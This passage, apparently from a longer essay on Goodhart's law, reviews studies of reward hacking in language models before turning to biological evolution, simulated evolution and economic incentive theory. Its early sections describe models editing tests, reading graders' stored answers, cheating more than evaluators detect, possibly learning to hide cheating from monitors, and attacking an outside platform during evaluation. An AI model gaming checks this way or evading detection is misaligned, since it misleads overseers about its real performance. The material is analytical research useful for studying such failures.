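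*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports the reverse in a different training environment. Models below a certain size showed no visible hacking. The hacking rate was 48 per cent at 7 billion parameters and 65 per cent at 14 billion. Hacking appeared only in models that could predict what the flawed evaluator would accept and explain how to exploit it. Three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had similar rates, so the effect isn't peculiar to one developer's models.

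A plausible explanation for the difference is that greater size made honest answers easier in the multimodal tasks and made the evaluator easier to exploit in the other environment. If so, the effect of size depends on whether a larger model learns to answer honestly faster than it learns to exploit the evaluator, and neither view gives a general rule for predicting this.

### Systematic errors or random ones

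Exploiting a proxy is a systematic error, because the learner leans towards outputs that the proxy overrates. If stronger models made mostly random mistakes instead, a perfect optimizer would be a poor picture of how they fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by putting the same question to a model at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

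error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong option has high bias and no variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, longer attempts were less consistent but about equally accurate. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about its own disconnection differently in nearly every attempt.

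Within the Qwen3 family, which ranges up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, although that trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of increasing size to imitate an optimizer step by step. As these networks grew, variance came to account for most of their error. This is evidence against the idea that larger networks automatically come to pursue a single objective consistently.

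Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a rise in it doesn't mean that systematic error is small or that random error is growing. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.4, half of it from variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.2, three-quarters of it from variance. Incoherence is higher in the larger model, at 75 per cent instead of 50, but variance has fallen from 0.2 to 0.15 and squared bias from 0.2 to 0.05.

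The measure is also poorly suited to detecting exploits. On programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues counted which automated tests the model's code passed, so code that gamed the tests would count as correct. A model could also consistently favor the proxy while its answers varied, if it earned a high proxy reward with a different trick each time. Hägele and colleagues expect fewer failures from the coherent pursuit of unintended goals, and conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

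### Newer generations of models

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured test-gaming directly in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the automated tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. A model that passes the tests must therefore have cheated, for instance by editing them or writing code that recognizes them.

On the more realistic tasks, which involve repairing large programs, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 76 per cent of one set. But the newer Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. These rates come from tasks that no honest solution can pass, and a model that cheats on them might seldom cheat on tasks it can solve.

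The details of the test mattered at least as much as the choice of model. On one set of short tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 per cent. On a set of larger tasks, an option to stop and ask for human help cut it from 54 to 9 per cent. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when it couldn't complete a task, but that training can't fully explain the drop, because the same option cut the older o3's rate from 49 to 12 per cent. A few sentences in the prompt can therefore change how models rank by cheating rate.

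METR, which tests what frontier models can do, found models cheating without trying to provoke it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, asked to write a fast program, wrote one that looked up the answer the grader had already computed. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests this may be because models could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, or because the tasks were harder.

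Ignorance of what the designers wanted doesn't explain all of this. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On one task, instructions not to cheat had almost no effect. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, but hadn't measured the overall frequency of cheating across models.

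A year later, cheating had become common enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements. The time horizon of a model is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different values:

| Treatment of runs where the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
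| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these values a robust measurement. An evaluator who had only the score would report the highest value, which is more than twenty times the lowest. The table shows how misleading a proxy can be when a capable model exploits it. It doesn't show a Goodhart drop, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, and METR believes that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were close to those of other leading models.

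GPT-5.6 Sol also had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software setup. This fits the limit view, but later comparisons don't show cheating rising steadily with capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates were 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs, and if the others had about as many, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and attributed much of the variation to how developers had trained the models.

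This behaviour can also harm outsiders: in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

By late 2026, some of the most capable models had some of the lowest rates of reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, but 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, while several models with freely available weights were among the worst.

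CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives a similar order but higher rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75 for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 for Grok. OpenAI and Anthropic also had the best-performing models on the center's separate test of paid freelance work, so across developers, more capable models don't necessarily cheat more.

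This contradicts a simple version of the limit view, on which greater capability by itself produces more exploitation. It is compatible with the view that harder optimization of an unchanged proxy eventually does harm, because developers who see cheating can repair the proxy or add training against the cheating. The low rates for Astra and Opus 5.5 may therefore reflect their developers' efforts more than how strong learners behave when nobody intervenes.

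### What could distort the trend

Developers' efforts to reduce cheating make it hard to isolate the effect of capability. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) states that the company trained GPT-5 to cheat less and to ask for clarification when a task is impossible or unclear. If developers do more of this training with each generation, cheating rates could fall even as models' ability to exploit proxies grows. Companies also differ in how much of this training they do, so models of similar capability would cheat at very different rates.

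Evaluators also give stronger models harder tasks, which have fewer honest solutions, so the measured rate of exploitation can rise without any change in the model. This may partly explain the gap between HCAST and RE-Bench. ImpossibleBench avoids the problem by making every task impossible, but the type of task still mattered greatly. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the large repair tasks and 2.9 per cent of comparable short ones.

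A third distortion arises when a model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that a training method cut covert behaviour in o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but warns that the models may also have become better at noticing evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is. Recognizing a test could also make a model look less safe than it is, because it may treat an artificial task as a game in which finding loopholes is allowed. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its evaluation environment, and the model still cheated more than any earlier model.

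Detection has changed as well. When METR compared two of its detection methods on the same runs of an older Claude model, they agreed on two cases of cheating, but one method found two more and the other found a different one. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, which earlier evaluations rarely had access to, uncovered many cases. Better detection could explain part of any recorded increase since then. Missed cases could also hide an increase, if newer models cheat in subtler ways. Zhong and colleagues found that automated monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on short programming tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on the large ones.

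Training against detected cheating could make this worse. The measured rate falls whether a model stops cheating or only learns to hide it, so the detector becomes another proxy to exploit. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR wrote that it might become more worried if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary test before release can't rule this out, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

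## What does biological evolution show?

Natural selection has run for billions of years without guidance, so biology offers evidence about how close such a search gets to an optimum. Ngo's example of a perfect brain for leaving descendants and Turner's example of wolves with sniper rifles both illustrate the claim that selection stays far from the best possible design, but neither measures how far.

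Evolution can also test Goodhart's law, but only where one quantity stands in for another. Natural selection raises fitness, which is roughly an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Nobody chose fitness as a proxy for something else, so selection has no true reward to damage. Animals, however, pursue things that helped their ancestors reproduce, such as sweet food or a large nest site, rather than calculating their expected number of descendants. These evolved preferences act as a proxy reward, with fitness as the true reward. In computer simulations of evolution, the score researchers select for is a proxy for what they want.

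| Process | Optimizer | What it raises | Goal behind that quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Differences in survival and reproduction | Fitness | None |
| An animal's choices | The animal | Whatever its preferences favour | Fitness |
| Evolution in a computer | A selection program | A score | What the researcher wants |

### The bet that animals are near the optimum

Many biologists treat animals as if selection had already found the best option. They list what an animal could do, calculate the fitness of each option and predict that the animal will choose the one with the highest fitness. Suppose a chick in a brood of n survives with probability 1 − n/10. A brood of four then produces 2.4 survivors on average, a brood of five 2.5 and a brood of six 2.4, so this optimality model predicts that the bird will lay five eggs.

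The prediction requires an assumption that the biologist Alan Grafen named the phenotypic gambit in 1984. A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour. *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology* explains that modellers who use the gambit assume these traits reflect the underlying genes closely enough to ignore the genetic details. The gambit resembles the argmax idealization, because the modeller predicts the best outcome without modelling the process that would produce it.

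Genetics can make the gambit fail. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria better than people with none, while people with two copies get sickle-cell disease. Where malaria is common, one copy is best, but a population can't consist only of people with one copy, because on average half the children of two such people have either no copy or two. *The emotion system promotes diversity and evolvability* adds that a population's starting point can determine which fitness peak it climbs. If fitness depends on what other members of the population do, the peaks also move.

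*Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird*, a study of blue tits, tested a narrower version of the gambit, that correlations between visible traits match the correlations between the genes behind them. For the traits as a whole, they matched well enough. But the visible correlation between docility and aggression during handling was −0.46, while the genetic correlation was −0.75. A biologist who relied on the visible correlation would underestimate how much selection on either trait changes the other.

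In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected to the idea that selection optimizes each trait. They compared many traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Mosaics may fit these spaces perfectly, but the spaces exist because round arches leave gaps. A trait can likewise be a by-product of how a body grows, or spread by chance. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one adaptive explanation failed, its supporters proposed another, so no observation ever counted against the idea.

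In the brood example, suppose the birds actually lay four eggs. The modeller could add an assumption that raising five chicks makes the mother less likely to survive the winter, and four eggs could then be optimal. If someone confirmed this effect by measuring it, that would be a discovery. Without that measurement, the match between model and bird is weak evidence that selection reached the optimum, because the modeller chose the assumption to produce the match.

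### Advantages too small for selection

Population genetics gives a more direct limit. In a finite population, some individuals leave more offspring by luck, so gene variants become more or less common at random, a process called genetic drift. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes, 2022) defines the drift barrier as the smallest disadvantage that selection can reliably act against. It equals 1/Nₑ in organisms with one copy of each gene and 1/(2Nₑ) in those with two. Nₑ is the effective population size, which measures the strength of drift and is usually far below the number of individuals that reproduce.

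According to Lynch (2018), in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, Nₑ ranges from about 100,000 in multicellular organisms to about a billion in bacteria. For an animal with two copies of each gene and an Nₑ of 100,000, the barrier is therefore five parts in a million. Suppose each copy of a new mutation raises fitness by one part in a million. The standard formula for its chance of spreading through the whole population, relative to a mutation with no effect, is

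4Nₑs / (1 − e^(−4Nₑs)),

where s is the advantage per copy. Here 4Nₑs is 0.4, so the helpful mutation is only 1.21 times as likely to spread as a neutral one. A harmful mutation of the same size is still 0.81 times as likely. In a bacterium with an Nₑ of a billion, the same advantage is a thousand times the barrier. The helpful mutation is then about 2,000 times as likely to spread as a neutral one, and the harmful mutation almost never spreads.

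The barrier allows only a small shortfall in any single trait. The difference between four and five eggs in the brood example is 4 per cent, thousands of times the barrier, so drift wouldn't explain why a bird lays four. In a model by Lynch where a trait has an intermediate best value, the average loss of fitness from drift alone is about 1/(4Nₑ), or 2.5 parts in a million at an Nₑ of 100,000. But ten thousand such traits would together reduce fitness by about 2.5 per cent.

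Lynch and colleagues think that small shortfalls do add up. They compared the maximum growth rates of 934 species and other groups. Among animals and other complex-celled organisms that feed on organic matter, an organism a hundred times heavier than another grows about 60 per cent more slowly relative to its mass. Models that consider only physical limits, such as the surface area through which a cell takes in food, predict a drop of about 68 to 78 per cent. Lynch and colleagues suggest instead that larger organisms grow more slowly because they have smaller populations and so accumulate more mutations that are slightly harmful. Bacteria, by contrast, appear to grow about as fast as their protein-making machinery allows. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the harmful mutations from the growth rates and general theory.

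Mutation rates provide a second comparison. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so selection should favour genes that prevent them, but the benefit per gene is small. The rate per generation is 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled organisms with huge populations than in vertebrates, as the theory predicts. *Wanted*, a paper on biological noise, gives an r² of about 0.8 for the fit between the theory and mutation rates across cellular life, which means about 80 per cent of the variation follows the predicted pattern. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, it is less clear that the theory explains the differences within mammals, or even within vertebrates.

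These comparisons give the limit view some support. A larger population is a stronger optimizer, in that smaller advantages affect the outcome, and it seems to come closer to what selection favours.

### Peaks that take too long to reach

Evolution faces obstacles besides drift. Biologists picture evolution as a climb on a fitness landscape, which gives every possible genotype a fitness and treats genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. A genotype is a local peak if no single mutation improves it. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) distinguishes two ways the climb can fail. It can stop on a low peak, or it can take exponentially long to reach any peak, even if there is only one.

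In 2019, the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev used the slow kind of failure to challenge the assumption that populations quickly reach a local peak. *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (Cohen, Cooper and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote, restates his construction. The construction assumes steepest ascent, where the population always takes the single mutation that raises fitness most. Biologists often use steepest ascent to model large populations with low mutation rates.

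A version with four genes and invented fitness values shows how the construction works. Each gene is either 0 or 1, and the population starts at 0000:

| Step | Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 0 |
| 1 | 1000 | 2 |
| 2 | 1100 | 4 |
| 3 | 1110 | 7 |
| 4 | 1111 | 10 |
| 5 | 0111 | 12 |
| 6 | 0011 | 14 |

The peak, 0011, is two mutations away from the start. The short route goes through 0010, which has a fitness of 1. But 1000 has a fitness of 2, so steepest ascent moves there instead and needs six steps to reach the peak.

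Each additional pair of genes roughly doubles the number of steps in the climb. The population first climbs the landscape it would have without the new pair, then acquires the pair's two mutations. These change the effects of the old genes so that their best combination is now the one they started from, and the old genes have to change all the way back. With n pairs of genes, the climb takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps, or 2,046 steps for 20 genes and about 2.25 quadrillion for 100, although the peak is still two mutations from the start.

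The result depends on the rule the population follows. In the four-gene example, a population that took a random helpful mutation at each step would have a one in six chance of reaching the peak in two steps. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes a class of single-peaked landscapes where random ascent is always quick but steepest ascent, the greediest rule, can take exponentially long.

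On other landscapes, evolution can take too long to reach a peak under any rule that moves uphill one mutation at a time. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studies the NK model, in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K other genes. He proves that if K is 2 or more, some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. But if genes interact only in pairs and the network of interactions has no loops, no uphill path for n genes takes more than n(n + 1)/2 steps, which is 5,050 for 100 genes.

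The hardness proofs concern worst cases and don't show that real organisms face such landscapes. When Kaznatcheev wrote in 2013, the largest fully measured landscape covered only six sites in a genome. He cites an experiment in which *E. coli* bacteria were still improving after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. This is consistent with a very long climb, but Kaznatcheev acknowledges that the bacteria might instead be crossing small valleys from one easily reached peak to the next. He also cites an estimate that as few as 100 helpful mutations may have spread in the first 20,000 generations. The landscapes also simplify evolution, because over long periods organisms change their environment, which changes the fitness of each genotype.

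If real landscapes are often this hard, the bounded-learner view is right that the optimum can be irrelevant to where a search gets in any realistic time. But fitness rises at every step of these climbs. If the same search had been climbing a flawed proxy, the proxy would have kept rising for as long as anyone ran it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof of unbounded loss requires only that the proxy pass a threshold, so a slow climb protects the designer only if that threshold is still far off.

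### Preferences that fail in new surroundings

An animal's preferences can be bad guides to fitness even after a long period of selection. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that some theories make an animal's decisions easy only by assuming that evolution has already solved the hard problem, and that no feasible search can reliably solve it. Selection therefore may not have found the best available proxy for fitness.

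A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural cue that an animal prefers to the real thing. For example, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant model egg instead of their own. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* measured the kind of preference that makes this possible. It tested cichlid fish that shelter in empty snail shells, using printed replicas with features up to three standard deviations above the natural average. The most common result was an open-ended preference, meaning the fish liked the most exaggerated replicas in the tested range best. These replicas were still plausible shells, so the experiment doesn't show that the fish would choose a shell that harmed them.

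Selection can leave a preference open-ended if choosing a slightly exaggerated option usually helps and harmful extremes are rare. Suppose a fish has a one in a million chance of meeting a shell that is too large, and choosing it would halve the fish's fitness. A gene for avoiding such shells would raise expected fitness by half a part in a million. If Nₑ is 100,000, that is a tenth of the drift barrier, so selection would hardly favour the gene. The preference works well where the fish's ancestors lived but may be badly wrong elsewhere, like the correlated proxies that Laidlaw and colleagues study.

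An exaggerated signal doesn't always get a stronger response. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes an experiment in which researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The researchers expected the parents to bring more food, but the calls didn't increase feeding, and the males fed their young less often.

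An ecological trap is a habitat that animals choose even though they would have higher fitness elsewhere. Many water insects find streams by the polarized light that water reflects, but roads and buildings can reflect it more strongly. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes how insects lay their eggs on these surfaces, where the eggs die.

*A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* describes a worm that grows inside mantids and makes them jump into water, where it spends the next stage of its life. Infected mantids move towards polarized light, which is a good sign of year-round water. Asphalt polarizes light to a similar degree, and in a field experiment infected mantids walked on asphalt roads more often than on cement ones. The researchers call the trap "potential" because they didn't measure how many worms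 died as a result.

In these cases, the animal prefers the option with the higher proxy reward and the lower true reward. It isn't searching any harder than its ancestors did, but people have put an exploit where it can easily find it. In the rare-exploit example, the probability of drawing an exploit depended on both the number of candidates and the share that were exploits. Road builders raised that share, and limiting the number of candidates doesn't lower it.

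Selection can repair the proxy, since animals that avoid the trap leave more offspring. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* therefore predicts that traps will be short-lived, and mentions city moths that evolved to be less sensitive to artificial light. But it says a rigid enough preference could persist while a population collapses. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* did not find enough evidence of a similar repair. Insects that had long lived among artificial polarizing surfaces tried to breed on one no less often than insects at a well-preserved site. One possible reason is that selection for avoidance is weak, because few of the insects fall into traps and those that do can still breed elsewhere.

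### Loopholes in simulated evolution

Evolution in a computer, unlike biological evolution, has a designer with a goal. The program copies candidate solutions, changes the copies at random and keeps those with higher scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of what happened when they tried this.

The researcher Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored creatures by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Scores were sometimes almost ten times higher, because the new creatures were heavy heads on long poles. They kicked the foot of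 the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the block that had been lowest ended up high in the air.

The other case involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. It scored each program by the number of tests the program passed. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and others in its generation then received perfect scores.

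These searches were far from perfect optimizers, but they exploited the scores because the exploit was simpler than the intended solution. A tall body falls over without any coordination, while jumping requires parts that work together. Lehman and colleagues note that exploits are often simpler than the intended solution, so even weak optimizers can find them.

The accounts show that weak search can find loopholes, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, some of which describe solutions that were simply better than anyone expected. Nobody counted the runs in which evolution did what the researcher wanted, so the collection gives no rate to compare with the cheating rates of language models.

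### Where gradient training differs

Biology supports the bounded-learner view in that an optimizer may run for a very long time without reaching the argmax, and the path it takes can matter more than the endpoint. But biology doesn't show that such an optimizer is harmless. Larger populations come closer to what selection favours, which supports the limit view, but in the landscapes that Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez describe, a greedier search doesn't always reach the peak sooner.

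Both sides have to be careful about extending these lessons to neural networks. A mutation usually changes a genome in one place or a few, and selection acts only on the organism as a whole. Gradient descent calculates how each parameter affects the training score and adjusts all of them together. Networks can therefore probably reach designs that no series of single helpful mutations would produce, which weakens the comparison with wolves. The proofs about long climbs apply to strings of zeros and ones that change one place at a time, so they don't settle the question for networks.

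The policy gradient is closer to selection because it also works from sampled variants and their scores. Its rough counterpart to drift is sampling error. If a model solves a problem half the time, its measured success rate over 1,000 samples is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points, and a single update can easily miss an advantage smaller than that. Designers can reduce the error to about 0.16 points by drawing 100,000 samples, or they can average over many updates, but a species can't increase its population at will.

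Pretraining further weakens the comparison, because a language model may already have learned tricks that GenProg had to find through random changes to code. Evidence from blind search may therefore understate how easily a language model finds the same exploits.

Ecological traps are a better guide to networks, because they depend less on how a preference formed than on where the animal uses it. An insect that lays its eggs on a road, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level, is following a cue that worked in the conditions that shaped it. Selection corrects the insect's preference only over many generations, after many insects have lost their eggs, whereas a designer can see one failure, change the reward and train again. That may not fix the problem, since Krcah's second scoring rule also had a loophole.

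## What do human organizations show?

Economists assume that firms optimize, much as biologists assume that animals do. To predict how a tax will change prices, an economist usually assumes that every firm chooses the output with the highest profit, although few managers could calculate it. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, defended this practice with what people now call the "as if" argument. Expert billiard players can't do the geometry of their shots, but they play as if they could, or they wouldn't be experts. Firms likewise behave as if they maximized profit, because competition removes those that don't. A firm whose decisions happen to maximize its returns will prosper and expand, even if it makes them by habit or chance, while other firms will tend to lose resources.

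If this is right, competition can make firms behave like perfect optimizers even when nobody in them is one. Theorems about perfect optimizers would then apply to these firms.

### From survival to optimality

Three years earlier, Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made a milder argument from selection. A firm survives if it makes a profit, even if a higher profit was possible. Its success depends on how it compares with its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Selection can therefore favor only what firms have tried.

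Alchian still thought economists could predict which way an industry would move. Suppose wages rise and no manager changes the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the industry's average use of labour falls, as economists would predict.

Even without selection, a model of perfect optimizers can correctly predict the direction of a change when the real decision-makers are far from perfect. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), cites Gary Becker's point that demand falls when prices rise under many decision rules, including irrational ones. If shoppers with $60 each divide it at random between apples and other goods, they spend $30 on apples on average, which buys 30 apples at $1 each or 15 at $2. So buying less when prices rise is not evidence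 that people maximize anything.

Getting the direction right achieves much less than predicting the optimum, and Alchian doubted that firms would converge to the optimum. He compared a firm that learns by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without reaching the top of the mound. In a changing environment, a firm can't compare today's results with yesterday's to see whether its last change helped.

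Long survival isn't good evidence of skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have again won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and someone who saw only those pairs might credit the leaders with skill.

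Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined the conditions under which selection would favour maximizers. Some firm must already be maximizing profit, and firms must persist in the behaviour that made them profitable. Chance therefore doesn't belong on Friedman's list of possible causes, because a firm that picks its output at random may grow after a lucky year, but its next choice will be no better. Profitable firms must also expand. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one earns 12 per cent a year and pays out half, while the other earns 10 per cent and reinvests everything. After fifty years, the less profitable firm is more than six times as large as the other. Winter (2016) writes in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that his models made Friedman's conclusion depend on several assumptions Friedman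 had never mentioned.

Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) proves a version of Friedman's claim under explicit assumptions. Firms in the model can pay for production only from retained earnings. A profit maximizer drives out another firm if it consistently earns a higher return on investment, the other firm has no increasing returns, and the two owners are equally patient. If the other owner is more patient, the maximizer can lose. An owner's discount factor is the weight she puts on next year's consumption relative to this year's. An owner with a factor of 0.95 who earns 10 per cent will outlast one with a factor of 0.90 who earns 15 per cent, because 0.95 × 1.10 (1.045) is greater than 0.90 × 1.15 (1.035).

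Even when only maximizers survive, the market may not behave as the textbook model predicts. As firms grow, their output changes prices, and the new prices change which firms are most profitable. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, these changes never stop, so the economy never settles at the equilibrium that the "as if" argument was meant to justify.

Selection can favor firms that don't maximize profit or aren't the most skilled. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that firms with market power may survive better by being spiteful. For example, a firm that floods the market and cuts its own profit from 10 to 8 and its rival's from 10 to 5 has improved its relative position. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance is skill plus luck. If luck persists from year to year and is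 heavy-tailed, the top performers increasingly owe their position to luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. Luck in this model resembles the heavy-tailed proxy errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang study, with performance as the proxy and skill as the true reward.

Neural network training meets some of Winter's conditions better than a market does. A network keeps its parameters from one update to the next, and training strengthens whatever earned reward. The proxy usually stays fixed during a run, whereas market prices change. Training most often fails the condition that the best behaviour must already be present to be selected, because it may never sample that behaviour.

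### Good enough

Simon thought that people who made the "as if" argument were answering the wrong question, because researchers can watch people make decisions. He also rejected Friedman's comparison with physicists who ignore air resistance, because physicists ignore it where it hardly matters, so their assumption isn't unrealistic. As with Norton's limits, someone has to find out where the idealization works.

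Simon's alternative was satisficing. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, a standard for "good enough", and takes the first option that meets it. If options turn up in random order, this amounts to picking at random among the acceptable ones, as the satisficer in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

Suppose the owner of a house receives one offer a week, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and accepts the first that reaches 80. On average she waits for five offers and sells at 90. One more offer has a 20 per cent chance of beating 80, by 10 on average, so it is worth 2 to her. If waiting a week costs her 2, 80 is the best threshold, and she is optimizing even if she doesn't know it. Simon allowed that satisficing with adaptive aspirations might match optimal choice in the long run, once the optimizer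 counts the cost of search.

If waiting costs only 0.02 a week, the best level is 98. Cheaper search therefore moves an adaptive satisficer towards the top of the range, as the limit view predicts. A seller who sticks to 80 still sells at 90 on average, however cheap search becomes. So whether satisficing protects against a bad proxy depends on whether the standard for "good enough" stays fixed.

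Limited reasoning also explains why organizations use proxies at all. In the 1930s, Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two managers agreed on the programme's purpose but kept arguing over whether to spend money on maintenance or on play supervisors. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody could measure that. Each manager fell back on a subgoal he could judge, a well-kept green space for one and supervised play for the other. Simon lists replacing vague goals with measurable ones among the standard ways people make hard decisions manageable. A more capable organization might pursue its proxies harder but might also need fewer of them.

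### A worker who optimizes perfectly

The best-known Goodhart result in economics comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). It models a worker as a perfect optimizer who always divides his effort among several tasks in the way that is best for him. The employer can measure some of these tasks better than others. In one example, a teacher can drill pupils in the skills that a test covers or encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

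A small version shows how the harm arises. Let a be the teacher's effort on tested skills and b her effort on everything else. She gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of either, plus a bonus of p for each unit of a. Her effort costs her ½a² + ½b² + ½ab, where the last term makes each task more tiring the more she does of the other. She therefore maximizes

(1 + p)a + b − ½a² − ½b² − ½ab,

which gives a = (2 + 4p)/3 and b = (2 − 2p)/3 for bonuses up to 1. Suppose pupils need both kinds of teaching, so that the true value of her work is a × b.

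| Bonus (p) | Effort on tested skills (a) | Effort on everything else (b) | True value (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the teacher works harder overall and neglects her other work only slightly. Above a bonus of 0.25, measured effort keeps rising but true value falls. If the two tasks didn't compete for her effort, so that the cost were just ½a² + ½b², her effort on everything else would stay at 1 and every increase in the bonus would raise true value. This competition plays the same role as the resource limit in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes.

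Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it. In some cases a fixed salary is best, even though the employer could measure and pay for part of the work.

The teacher is a perfect optimizer in every row of the table, and only the strength of the incentive changes. A bounded teacher might adjust only halfway from her old habits towards her new optimum. With a bonus of 0.5, she would choose a = 1 and b = 0.5, which is what a perfect optimizer chooses with a bonus of 0.25. Her partial adjustment would protect the pupils, but doubling the bonus would remove that protection.

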